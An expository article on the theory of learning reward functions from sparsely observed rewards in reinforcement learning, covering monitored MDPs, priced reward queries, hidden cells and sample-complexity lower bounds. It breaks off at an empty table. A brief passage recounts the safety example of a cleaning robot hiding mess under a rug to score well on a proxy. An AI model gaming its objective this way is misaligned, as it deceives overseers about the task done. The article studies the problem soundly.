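# Learning rewards that are seldom observed: lower bounds and the structural assumptions that escape them

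## The problem: learning a reward function from few observed rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The usual theory assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action, but in practice it often does not. A person may have to supply the reward, and people are slow, expensive and sometimes unavailable. The agent then knows the reward for only a small share of the situations it could meet and has to infer the rest. Whether it can do so depends partly on how many rewards it sees and partly on what we can assume about the others.

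### States, actions and a table of rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A robot that clears desks provides a small example. It is a simplified version of the office-cleaning robot that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses to illustrate its problems. At each step the robot is in one of four states, depending on whether it faces a sweet wrapper, a phone, a mug or a sheet of paper. It can throw the object away, set it aside for the owner, or leave it where it is. If it leaves the object, it faces the same one at the next step; otherwise a new object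 turns up at random. A supervisor occasionally scores the robot's latest action on a scale from −1 to 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, the fourth reward is weighted by 0.9³, or about 0.73. The return includes later rewards because an action can affect them. A robot that leaves a phone on the desk might lose no reward now, but it stays stuck in front of the phone and earns nothing at the next desk.

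With S states and A actions, the reward function is a table with S rows and A columns, and so N = SA cells. The robot's table has twelve. After a morning's work it might look like this:

| | Throw away | Set aside | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 1 | ? | ? |
| Phone | ? | 1 | ? |
| Mug | ? | ? | 0 |
| Paper | ? | ? | ? |

The robot may have visited all twelve cells by now, some of them dozens of times, but the supervisor has revealed only three scores. Each visit to a cell is a step, and each score the supervisor reveals is a label. If the supervisor scores any given visit with probability p = 0.05 (the observation probability), the robot needs twenty visits to a cell, on average, to get its first label there.

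Each question mark stands for a real reward that the agent does not see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. The agent must still maximise the whole return, including the part it cannot see.

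The robot can learn the transitions from unlabelled steps alone, for instance that a phone left on a desk is still there a moment later. If it also had the full reward table, it could compute the best policy by standard planning methods. But however many unlabelled steps it sees, it can't learn whether throwing a phone away scores 1 or −1 unless it has some reason to connect that cell of the table with cells whose labels it has seen. A human reader can fill in the cell at once because they know about phones.

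*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this problem, in which the agent sees the full state but does not always observe the reward, from the better-known problem of partial observability, in which the agent has an incomplete view of the state.

### Sparse reward and sparsely observed reward

Sparse rewards and sparsely observed rewards are different problems. A reward is sparse if it is zero in most cells, though the agent may observe all of those zeros. A reward is sparsely observed if the agent learns its value in only a few cells or on only a few visits, whatever that value is.

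A game in which the player scores only after finding a hidden key has a sparse reward. The agent sees a reward of zero in each room it searches and learns that the points are not there. The hard part is reaching the key. The desk robot has a different problem. Most of its cells could carry large rewards, positive or negative, and it reaches them easily, but it doesn't find out what those rewards were.

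Either problem can occur without the other. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. In one variant, every empty tile also has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. Rewards in this variant are neither rare nor mostly zero, yet the agent still has to press the button to find out what the coins are worth.

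The difference also affects how to store the data. In the hidden-key game, it is correct to record "no points" as a zero, but for the desk robot, recording an unobserved reward as zero is a serious mistake. If the supervisor was away when the robot threw out a phone and the software logs a zero, throwing out phones looks as harmless as leaving a mug. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this by recording a missing reward as ⊥, a symbol that is not a number.

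The literature does not always distinguish sparsely observed rewards from sparse reward values. *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposed Policy-Aware Matrix Completion, which treats the reward table as a matrix with missing entries and fills them in by assuming that the matrix has low rank, meaning roughly that a few row and column patterns generate most of it. The work became a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under the title *What Reward Structure Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward RL?* Both titles use the term "sparse reward", but the 2025 text gives it an unusual meaning, defining the "sparse-reward setting" as one in which the agent observes the reward for very few state-action pairs. A remark under its first theorem confirms that the theorem concerns sparse observation,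 not sparse values.

Shihab and colleagues compare their method with curiosity bonuses and similar exploration techniques, which address the hidden-key problem, and they report their largest Atari gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar. Those games are hard because points are rare, but the standard emulator reports the change in score at every step, including zeros. Unless the experimenters deliberately masked some of those rewards, the gains are evidence about exploration, and little evidence about learning rewards the agent wasn't shown. The poster's lay summary also uses the hidden key as its example of rare feedback.

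### Where the question came from

In AI safety, the question goes back to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), which listed five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. One of them arises when the true objective is impractical to evaluate often. For the office-cleaning robot, that objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The user can't do that for every training example, so the designer trains the robot on something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then do very well by hiding the mess under a rug.

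They offered semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for the problem, and credited much of their discussion of it to an informal essay by one of the paper's authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the timesteps or episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task), but its performance is judged on the reward from all of them. The visible fraction may be random, or the agent may choose when to request the reward.

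The obvious baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Amodei and colleagues expected this to be very slow. They wanted agents that learn almost as quickly as if every episode had a label, and suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

They were optimistic because the agent could find proxies. It might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. This seems right for dirt, but it depends on how the reward function is structured. They nearly acknowledged this when they wrote that success on the simple control tasks was likely because "the reward structure is very simple", though they did not say how simple it has to be.

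Experiments followed quickly. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* studied this setting for robots, whose reward may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as an object's unknown position or the user's mood. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. The humans compared pairs of short clips instead of scoring single actions. The result shows that a small share of feedback can be enough on some tasks, but it doesn't explain which features of those tasks made it enough.

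Keeping the number of human reward annotations as low as possible is still a practical goal. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) pursued it in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, for agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. The problem also arises without a human supervisor. Kazemipour and colleagues mention hardware failure and rewards that become inaccessible once a system is in use. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, point to health-care and marketing records, where rewards go missing because of irregular record-keeping or because the system censors values beyond a cut-off.

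The 2016 paper discussed this problem under the heading "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has since shifted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses it for the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, uses it for both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour at all. The theory of few observed rewards deals with the cost of evaluation. It mostly assumes that labels are correct apart from random noise. This is optimistic for human supervisors, but the problem is hard even under that assumption.

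### What a lower bound claims

Theorists judge how few labels are too few by sample complexity, the number of steps or labels needed to reach a stated goal with a stated probability. A common goal is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy has an expected return within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the desk robot's expected return must be within a tenth of a point of the best possible in at least 95% of training runs.

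To prove an upper bound, one gives an algorithm and shows that n samples are enough for it on every reward function in some class. A lower bound means that, for every algorithm, the class contains at least one reward function on which that algorithm needs at least n samples.

To prove a useful lower bound, one has to fix the algorithm first and then look for a reward function on which it fails, because for any single reward function, some algorithm needs no labels at all. For example, a robot hard-wired to set every object aside never learns anything, but it is optimal in an office where setting objects aside is right. For any other office, a robot with different wiring would be optimal without labels too.

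If F is the class of reward functions that one regards as possible, the quantity of interest is

n\*(F) = min over algorithms of ( max over R in F of the samples that the algorithm needs on R ).

A lower bound on n\*(F) does not show that the office at hand is hard, because the reward function that defeats the algorithm may never occur in practice. Proofs usually use a table of zeros with a single non-zero cell. A structural assumption makes F smaller by ruling out some tables before any data is seen, and n\*(F) can never go up when F gets smaller. How much the assumption helps depends on which tables it rules out, since it can exclude nearly every table and still leave the few that made the problem hard.

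### Two meanings of "tractable"

Authors often sum up such bounds by calling a problem tractable or intractable. Tractable may mean that the number of samples needed is polynomial in S and A. Ordinary reinforcement learning in a finite MDP, where the agent sees every reward, is tractable by this standard. Steier gives the rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

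Or they may mean the much stronger claim that the number of samples depends only on some smaller quantity, such as the number of features that determine the reward, and not on S or A at all. Steier lists several quantities that can replace the factor SA under the right assumptions.

The gap between the two is enormous because a state usually combines many facts. Suppose the desk robot describes its surroundings with 20 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the object is made of paper, whether somebody is sitting at the desk, and whether the bin is full. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states and, with three actions, 3,145,728 cells. A supervisor who labels each cell once, at ten seconds per label, needs 364 days without a break. With 30 variables, the labelling takes about a thousand years. The work grows linearly with the size of the table, and therefore exponentially with the number of variables.

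"Exponential" and "polynomial" therefore mean little unless we specify the quantity in which a bound grows. Shihab and colleagues write that structural assumptions cause a phase transition from exponential to polynomial sample complexity. But their lower bound for rewards without structure is of order SA/(pε²), which is already polynomial in S, A and 1/p. One can defend the claim by expressing both this bound and the bound for structured rewards in terms of the number of variables.

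An agent moves through an MDP with S states and A actions and sees the reward on only some of its visits. If every reward table is possible, how many steps and how many labels does any algorithm need to find a good policy, or to learn the table itself? Which restrictions on the table reduce those numbers, and are the reduced numbers polynomial in S and A or independent of them? What reason could anyone have, before seeing the missing rewards, to believe that such a restriction holds in their problem?

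## Who decides which rewards are seen: random gaps, priced queries and rewards never shown

The desk robot's supervisor scored a random 5% of its actions. Rewards can also go missing in less random ways, and it matters which one the agent faces. With random gaps, each visit to a cell reveals its reward with probability p, whatever the agent does. With priced queries, the agent sees a reward if and only if it pays a cost c. With hidden cells, a fixed set H of cells never reveals a reward, no matter how often the agent visits them or how much it would pay.

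Random gaps mostly cost time. As long as p is above zero, an agent that keeps returning to a cell will collect as many labels there as it wants, and for a table without structure the number of steps grows in proportion to N/p. Priced queries force the agent to weigh each label against what it could earn without it. Against hidden cells, neither time nor money helps. (In logged data the gaps can also depend on the policy that gathered it, which brings problems of its own.)

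### Hidden cells

Suppose the papers on the desks are confidential, so the supervisor never scores what the robot does with them. Let H be the set of hidden cells, and let R and R′ be two reward tables that differ only on H. Before the first step, an algorithm has the same history under both tables. If histories of t steps have the same probabilities under R and R′, then so do histories of t + 1 steps, because the algorithm chooses its next action from the history alone, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the log shows either ⊥, if the cell is in H, or a reward on which the tables agree. By induction, this holds for histories of every length. Since the algorithm computes its final policy from the history, it returns the same policies with the same probabilities under both tables.

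If R and R′ have different best policies, the algorithm must do badly on at least one of them. Suppose that under R, throwing a sheet of paper away scores 1 and setting it aside scores −1, and that R′ swaps these scores. Both actions bring up a random new object, so they differ only in their scores. A robot that throws paper away with probability q loses an average of 2(1 − q) points per sheet under R and 2q under R′. At least one of these losses is 1 or more, however many steps the robot takes.

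Statisticians call this a failure of identification. When ε is small enough, n\*(F) is infinite for any class F that contains both tables, so no amount of data is enough. The only remedy is an assumption that rules out R or R′ before any data arrive.

Some hidden cells are harmless. The supervisor gives 1, the maximum score, for setting a phone aside. Throwing the phone away can't score more than that, and it leads to the same random draw of the next object, so the robot can act optimally without learning that score.

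The agent also can't be sure which cells are hidden. If p = 0.05, it has about a 5% chance of seeing no label in 60 visits to a cell. After 60 visits without a label, it can be fairly confident that the cell's observation probability is below 0.05, but no number of such visits will prove that it is zero.

### Paying for labels

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied priced queries in work they had first presented at a 2016 workshop. Their simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, which is an MDP with a single state and K actions, or arms. In each of T rounds the learner picks an arm and decides whether to pay c to see the reward. It receives the reward either way. Let μ\* be the mean reward of the best arm and Rₜ the reward in round t, and let Qₜ be 1 if the learner pays in that round and 0 if it doesn't. The regret is then

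Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ\* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ].

The standard of comparison is a learner that already knows the best arm and so never pays for anything.

In an ordinary bandit, where the learner sees the reward of each play for free, the worst-case regret grows as T^(1/2). With a price on each label, it grows as T^(2/3). The T^(1/2) rate can be derived from two arms whose means differ by a gap Δ. The average of n noisy rewards has an error of about 1/√n, so telling the arms apart takes about 1/Δ² labels. Each label adds at most Δ to the regret, the loss from playing the worse arm once, so finding the better arm adds about 1/Δ in total. A learner that guesses instead risks a regret of TΔ. The worst gap for the learner is the one that makes these two amounts equal, Δ = T^(−1/2), which gives a regret of T^(1/2).

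When every label costs c and the mean rewards of two arms differ by Δ, finding the better arm costs about c/Δ². Playing the worse arm for all T rounds loses TΔ. These two losses are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which makes the regret about c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. The proof uses K coins, all fair except one, which pays out with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. After n labels, the probability of any event differs by at most ε√n from what it would be if all the coins were fair. A learner with far fewer than 1/ε² labels therefore behaves almost as if there were no better coin, and loses about ε on most rounds. Setting ε = (c/T)^(1/3) gives the bound.

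They also gave a simple method that achieves the rate. Take a standard bandit algorithm whose regret over n labelled rounds is at most C√n, buy labels for the first n rounds, and then play on without them. If the average loss per round gets no worse after the labels stop, the total regret is at most

cn + TC/√n,

which is smallest at n = (TC/2c)^(2/3). For a million rounds at c = 1, and ignoring constants, the regret is about 10,000, where an ordinary bandit would have 1,000. The learner buys about 10,000 labels, one for every hundred rounds. That share shrinks further as T grows, so with a fixed set of arms a learner can eventually do well with labels on almost none of its rounds.

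Krueger and colleagues took the exponent 2/3 from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers games in which the learner may see something other than its payoff. In that theory, games with two outcomes fall into four classes by worst-case regret: trivial (zero), easy (order T^(1/2)), hard (order T^(2/3)) and hopeless (order T). Bandits with priced labels are hard in this sense. Tucker and colleagues added the factor c^(1/3). Before both groups, Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, proved upper and lower bounds, matching up to logarithmic factors, for a version in which an adversary sets the rewards and the learner can pay to see the rewards of any number of arms in a round.

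In a bandit, a learner does best to buy all its labels at the start, because if it skips one, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use anything it learns later. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) extends this result to prices that differ between arms. A learner loses nothing by considering only policies that first buy labels and then commit to a single arm.

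Deciding when to stop querying is harder. A learner that values one label at a time will usually stop too early, because a single extra reward seldom changes which arm looks best. Krueger and colleagues proposed estimating how many more labels it would take to change which arm looks best, and querying only if that many labels cost less than some multiple of the expected regret from committing now. In Tucker and colleagues' simulations, this rule committed early and was more likely than their own rules to settle on the wrong arm. That mistake lost little reward when the arms were close or the horizon was short, and more otherwise.

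The argument for buying early assumes there is only one state. When situations vary, a label that is worthless now may be valuable in the next situation. Tucker and colleagues tested a rule that buys a label when it would reduce an upper bound on future regret by more than c. On records of which news articles Yahoo! visitors clicked, the rule did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without paying for labels. In a full MDP, the agent also has reason never to buy labels for some states. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs once in every game whatever the player does, so its reward can't affect the choice of policy. The agent can also learn the transitions for free before it buys its first label, and use them to work out which labels matter.

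Both lower-bound arguments rely on a gap that shrinks as T grows. If the gap has a fixed minimum Δ, the learner can stop requesting labels at some point and choose correctly from then on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) counts labels separately from regret. For a reward that is linear in d known features, it proves an upper bound of order d²/Δ² on the number of human preference queries, up to logarithmic factors and independent of T. In the paper's experiments, a practical variant for fine-tuning language models used about half as many queries as the standard method and performed about as well. This is weak evidence for the bound, since the variant is a different algorithm and nobody knows Δ for a language model.

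### Monitored Markov decision processes

Sometimes an agent must do more than wait for a reward to appear or query its value. It may have to walk to a room with a camera, or carry a sensor whose battery runs down. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced a framework for such cases, the Mon-MDP, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*.

A Mon-MDP consists of an environment, which is an ordinary MDP, and a monitor, which is a second process with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor's transitions can depend on what happens in the environment. At each step the agent observes both states and chooses an action for each part. The environment generates a reward rᵉ, and the monitor shows the agent either rᵉ or ⊥, which means the reward is hidden. The monitor also gives a reward rᵐ, which the agent always sees and which is typically negative. The agent must maximise the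 discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including any rᵉ it doesn't see.

All the patterns above fit this framework. A monitor that shows each reward with probability p produces random gaps. A monitor action "ask", with rᵐ = −c, produces priced queries. A cell is hidden if the monitor gives ⊥ for it in every monitor state and under every monitor action. The framework assumes that the monitor never shows a false reward, but a human supervisor might.

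Two Mon-MDPs are indistinguishable if they differ only in rewards that the agent can never see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem solvable if a single policy is optimal for every reward function that is indistinguishable from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise. In a hopeless problem, such as one where the monitor never shows anything, every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function. Kazemipour and colleagues are stricter and call a Mon-MDP unsolvable if it has even one reward that the agent can never observe. By that standard, the desk robot's problem is unsolvable if the score for throwing a phone away stays hidden, even though the robot knows what to do with phones. The policy-based definition is better for an agent that only has to act well.

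### Why optimism fails

Many exploration methods with guarantees rely on optimism. The agent begins with a high estimate of every reward and acts on its estimates. Each visit to a cell either earns the agent the high reward it estimated or lowers the estimate and leads the agent to look elsewhere.

This mechanism breaks down in Parisi and colleagues' corridor, where the agent must press a button, at a penalty, to see what the two coins are worth. The agent starts next to the small coin and can take it, walk to the large one, or press the button on the way to the large one. Its estimates for the two coins are equally high, so it takes the nearer one. It sees ⊥ instead of a number, so it cannot lower the estimate, and it makes the same choice in every later episode.

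If the agent cares enough about later rewards, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button. The agent can only learn this by pressing the button during training, but pressing it is a mistake under every reward table the agent considers possible. Posterior sampling fails for the same reason: the agent draws a plausible MDP at random and acts optimally for it, and no plausible MDP makes the button worth pressing. Krueger and colleagues' bandit has a small version of this problem, since requesting a label always looks worse by c than not requesting one.

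Parisi and colleagues solve this by keeping exploration separate from the reward estimates. Their agent counts how often it has tried each combination of environment and monitor, such as "at the large coin with the monitor on". When the least-tried combination falls too far behind, the agent goes there using a policy trained to reach chosen goals, regardless of the reward it expects on the way. They prove that the agent eventually converges to the optimal policy if each reward can be observed in at least some circumstances, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

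### Assuming the worst

When hidden cells matter, no agent can find the optimal policy, so a different goal is needed. Kazemipour and colleagues use a minimax criterion. They set every never-observable reward to its lowest possible value and call the best policy for the resulting problem minimax-optimal. In their illustration, an agent can go right to reach a snake, up to reach some gold bars, or left to an outcome it will never see. The left might hold a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but a minimax-optimal agent takes the gold. The criterion is well defined for every Mon-MDP and agrees with ordinary optimality if the agent can observe every reward. It doesn't always help the agent choose, though. Throwing away the confidential papers and setting them aside have the same worst case, so the robot may do either.

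The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm is optimistic about rewards it has seen, adding a bonus that shrinks with the number of observations, and assumes the minimum for rewards it has never seen. This pessimism alone would stop the agent from exploring cells whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes in which the agent ignores the task and seeks out unseen rewards. An upper confidence bound on the chance that the next visit will reveal an unseen reward guides this search.

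Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first finite sample-complexity bound for Mon-MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but

Õ( SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ) )

steps, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Here S and A count joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. A lower bound for a simpler bandit problem shows that the factor 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

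Only non-zero probabilities count towards ρ. A cell that reveals its reward on one visit in a million therefore multiplies the bound by a million, but if it never reveals its reward, it adds nothing, because the agent is no longer required to learn that reward. The theorem then compares the agent with a weaker policy, although the problem is no easier for the person who wants the task done.

The bound is very loose as a forecast of actual running times. The experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes (1 − γ)⁻⁵ ten billion. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not provide practical settings, and they tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment.

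The most informative experiment used a grid called Bottleneck, with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some cells also worth −10 whose reward is never shown. A button turned the monitor on, and each step with it on carried a penalty of 0.2. Over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest and avoid the cells with the hidden penalty, whether the active monitor showed the other rewards every time or only 5% of the time. Learning was much slower at 5%, as the factor 1/ρ would suggest. When the agent knew the monitor's rules in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. The comparison algorithm, from Parisi and colleagues, kept walking into the cells with the hidden penalty. Across 48 benchmarks, Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

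Bottleneck is a favourable test for pessimism, though, because its hidden rewards are the worst possible. The algorithm would have avoided them even if they had been high. The competing algorithm also did poorly partly because its estimates for rewards it never saw started at random values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it too would eventually converge if those estimates started out pessimistic.

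### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

People would normally judge an unscored action by similar actions they had seen scored, rather than assume the worst. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* takes this approach with a neural network, which learns to predict rewards from the labelled steps and then supplies predictions for all steps.

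The test used a plant-watering robot on a 10 × 10 grid with more than 10¹⁸ distinct states. The robot received +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it could request to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. With the learned reward model, the robot soon stopped making requests and watered well. A robot that recorded unseen rewards as zero kept making requests throughout, because watering without one appeared to earn nothing. A robot that discarded steps with unseen rewards made a request whenever it watered.

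In another version, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. Formally this problem is unsolvable, because the labels also fit a rule that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered plants on both sides and earned comparable rewards in each half. This doesn't contradict the proof about hidden cells, because the network treats similar-looking plants alike, which in effect rules out reward functions that distinguish the two halves. The experimenters had built a room where that assumption held.

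They then built one in which it was false by putting four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The cacti had a different code from ordinary plants in the robot's input, so the network could tell them apart, but it had not been trained on any labels for cacti. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the ordinary plants.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws N of these models and improves the policy against the average of the k that rate it worst. They tested it in a room where the monitored half held plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also held unfamiliar kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind 4.01 times per episode, compared with 3.28 times for ordinary plants in the monitored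 half. The 95% confidence interval for the unfamiliar kind ran from 0.81 to 8.02 over 30 runs, so the robot's behaviour towards it depended heavily on the network's random starting point. When optimised against the worst of ten models, the robot watered that kind at 19% of the former rate and watered ordinary plants somewhat more than before. Its caution came from disagreement among the models, not from evidence about what the unfamiliar plants needed, so it would leave most of them dry even if they needed water.

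## Why an unstructured reward needs a number of samples that grows with the table

The plant-watering robot learned from few rewards because its network treated similar plants alike. Without such an assumption, a label from one cell gives no information about any other, so the learner has to check the cells roughly one by one. We can prove this using only N of the infinitely many reward tables possible for N cells.

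### One non-zero cell among N

The N tables are called the spike family. Table i has a reward D > 0 in cell i and zero in every other cell. The proof gives the learner several advantages. It knows D, the transition rule, and that the true table is one of these N, and at each step it may pick any cell without having to travel there. Each visit reveals the cell's reward with probability p, independently of other visits. After T steps, the learner must name the cell that holds the spike.

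These advantages make the result stronger, because if a learner that can jump to any cell needs T steps, an agent that has to walk needs at least as many. n\*(F) never falls when F grows, so a lower bound for the N spike tables is also a lower bound for the class of all reward tables.

Suppose first that labels are exact. Take the desk robot's table of twelve cells, put the spike in one of them at random, and give the learner labels from seven different cells. The spike is among those seven with probability 7/12. If it isn't, five cells remain and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them, so a guess adds 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/12. The chance of success is 8/12, or two in three. With m labelled cells out of N, the same sum gives

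m/N + ((N − m)/N) × 1/(N − m) = (m + 1)/N.

A learner can choose each cell in the light of earlier labels, but on this family the freedom is worth nothing. Until the learner hits the spike, every label it sees is a zero, so it behaves exactly as it would on a blank table. Let M be the number of distinct cells for which it would have labels after T steps on a blank table. Averaged over the N possible positions, the spike lies in one of those cells with probability E[M]/N, and the final guess adds at most 1/N. Since T steps produce pT labels on average, and some of them may come from cells already labelled, E[M] is at most pT. Therefore

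average chance of success ≤ (pT + 1)/N.

At least one position of the spike is no easier for the learner than the average position, so the same limit applies to its worst case. (This move from an average over problems to a worst case is known as Yao's minimax principle.) A learner that wants to succeed with probability 2/3 wherever the spike is must therefore take

T ≥ (2N/3 − 1)/p

steps. For S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions and p = 0.01, N is 10,000 and the bound is about 667,000 steps. The desk robot that described its surroundings with 20 yes-or-no variables had 3,145,728 cells. If its supervisor scores 5% of its actions, the robot needs about 42 million steps, or 485 days at one action per second.

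This bound is nearly tight. A learner that goes through the cells in a fixed order, staying at each one until it sees a label, never sees two labels for the same cell. Its chance of success is almost exactly (pT + 1)/N as long as pT is well below N.

The bound does not depend on the height of the spike, because a reward of 0.001 is as easy to tell from zero as a reward of 1,000 when labels are exact.

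### Noisy labels

If each label equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1, one label is no longer enough to tell whether a cell holds the spike. The label might be 0.8 for a cell whose true reward is zero, or −0.3 for a cell whose true reward is 0.1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well data can separate two hypotheses. It is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to the data. For one label from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean either 0 or D, the divergence is D²/2, and for n independent labels it is nD²/2. To separate the hypotheses reliably, the learner needs a total divergence of order 1, which takes on the order of 1/D² labels. Majumdar (2026), in *Greedy Is Enough*, proves a version of this for a single action. If n times the squared size of the action's effect is below some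 small constant, any method for deciding whether the effect exists is wrong at least a third of the time in the worse of the two cases. With D = 0.1, each label contributes 0.005 to the divergence, so deciding about one cell takes a few hundred labels.

Any of the N cells could be the one that matters, so the learner has to spread its labels over all of them. A change-of-measure argument makes this exact by comparing the probability of an event, here "the learner names cell i", under two different reward tables.

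Write P₀ for probabilities when the table is blank and Pᵢ for probabilities when the spike is in cell i. Let nᵢ be the number of labels the learner collects from cell i, and E₀ the average on the blank table. The two tables produce different data only when the learner receives a label from cell i. Its rule for choosing the next cell is the same in both cases, and a visit that reveals nothing is equally likely in both. The total divergence is therefore

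KL(P₀, Pᵢ) = (D²/2) × E₀[nᵢ].

By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2) between the two tables. Applied to the event that the learner names cell i, this gives

Pᵢ(names i) ≤ P₀(names i) + (D/2) × √E₀[nᵢ].

The last step averages this over all N cells. The learner names only one cell, so the terms P₀(names i) add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/N. The label counts on the blank table add up to pT on average, which leaves pT/N per cell, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. So

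average chance of success ≤ 1/N + (D/2) × √(pT/N).

For success with probability 2/3, the number of steps must satisfy

T ≥ (4N/(pD²)) × (2/3 − 1/N)²,

which is about 1.8 N/(pD²) for a large table. With N = 10,000, p = 0.01 and D = 0.1, that comes to 178 million steps. For D above about 1.6, the bound for exact labels is the larger of the two. It still applies, because a learner with exact labels could always add the noise itself.

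Collecting n labels from every cell and choosing the cell with the highest average comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. Each zero cell has a higher average than the spike with probability at most exp(−nD²/4), so the chance that at least one does is at most N exp(−nD²/4), which equals 1/3 when n = 4 ln(3N)/D². In the example, this is about 4,100 labels per cell, compared with the lower bound of 178.

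### The same bound in the theory of bandits

For a bandit with K arms and free labels, this argument leads to the classical result that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order at least √(KT). *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2014) starts from this result and derives bounds for richer kinds of feedback. The regret bound follows from the worst-case gap, as in the two-arm calculation that gave T^(1/2). With K arms that gap is of order √(K/T), and an algorithm that loses this much on most of the T rounds has regret of order √(KT). Tucker and colleagues' proof for priced labels also uses a spike family, made of coins that are all fair except one, so its baseline is one half instead of the zero in the tables here.

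Majumdar gives the identification version of the lower bound for M actions. He studies language-model agents that can call tens of thousands of tools, only a few of which matter. In his theorem, one action has mean reward Δ, all others have mean zero, and the noise has variance 1. With fewer than cM/Δ² samples, where c is a constant, every algorithm, adaptive or not, picks the wrong action with probability at least 1/3 on some instance.

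The theorem is right, but the printed proof has a gap. It compares two spike tables directly, without a blank one, so it needs a spike that the learner seldom visits. To find one, Majumdar takes, for each i, the expected number of visits to action i when the spike is at i, and argues that these M numbers average at most T/M because visits add up to T. But visits add up to T only within one table, and these counts come from M different tables. A learner that finds the spike early and stays on it visits it nearly T times in every table, so the average can be close to T. Starting from the blank table closes the gap, because all the counts then come from the same experiment. It also repairs the constant, since averaging over all N tables gives an error of 1/3 directly, while the inequality Majumdar applies to two tables can't show an error above 1/4 for any c.

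The bound holds even for sparse problems, in which only k of the M actions have any effect, because every table in his hard family has exactly one action with an effect. He nevertheless presents it as a consequence of not assuming sparsity. His own guarantee for sparse problems, which grows only with the logarithm of M, doesn't contradict the bound because it assumes that the data already contain enough trials of every action that matters.

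### Labels and steps

The factors N and 1/p in these bounds have different causes, which is easiest to see by changing p while keeping the table at 10,000 cells. The figures are the lower bounds for success with probability 2/3.

| Observation probability p | Steps, exact labels | Steps, noisy labels with D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
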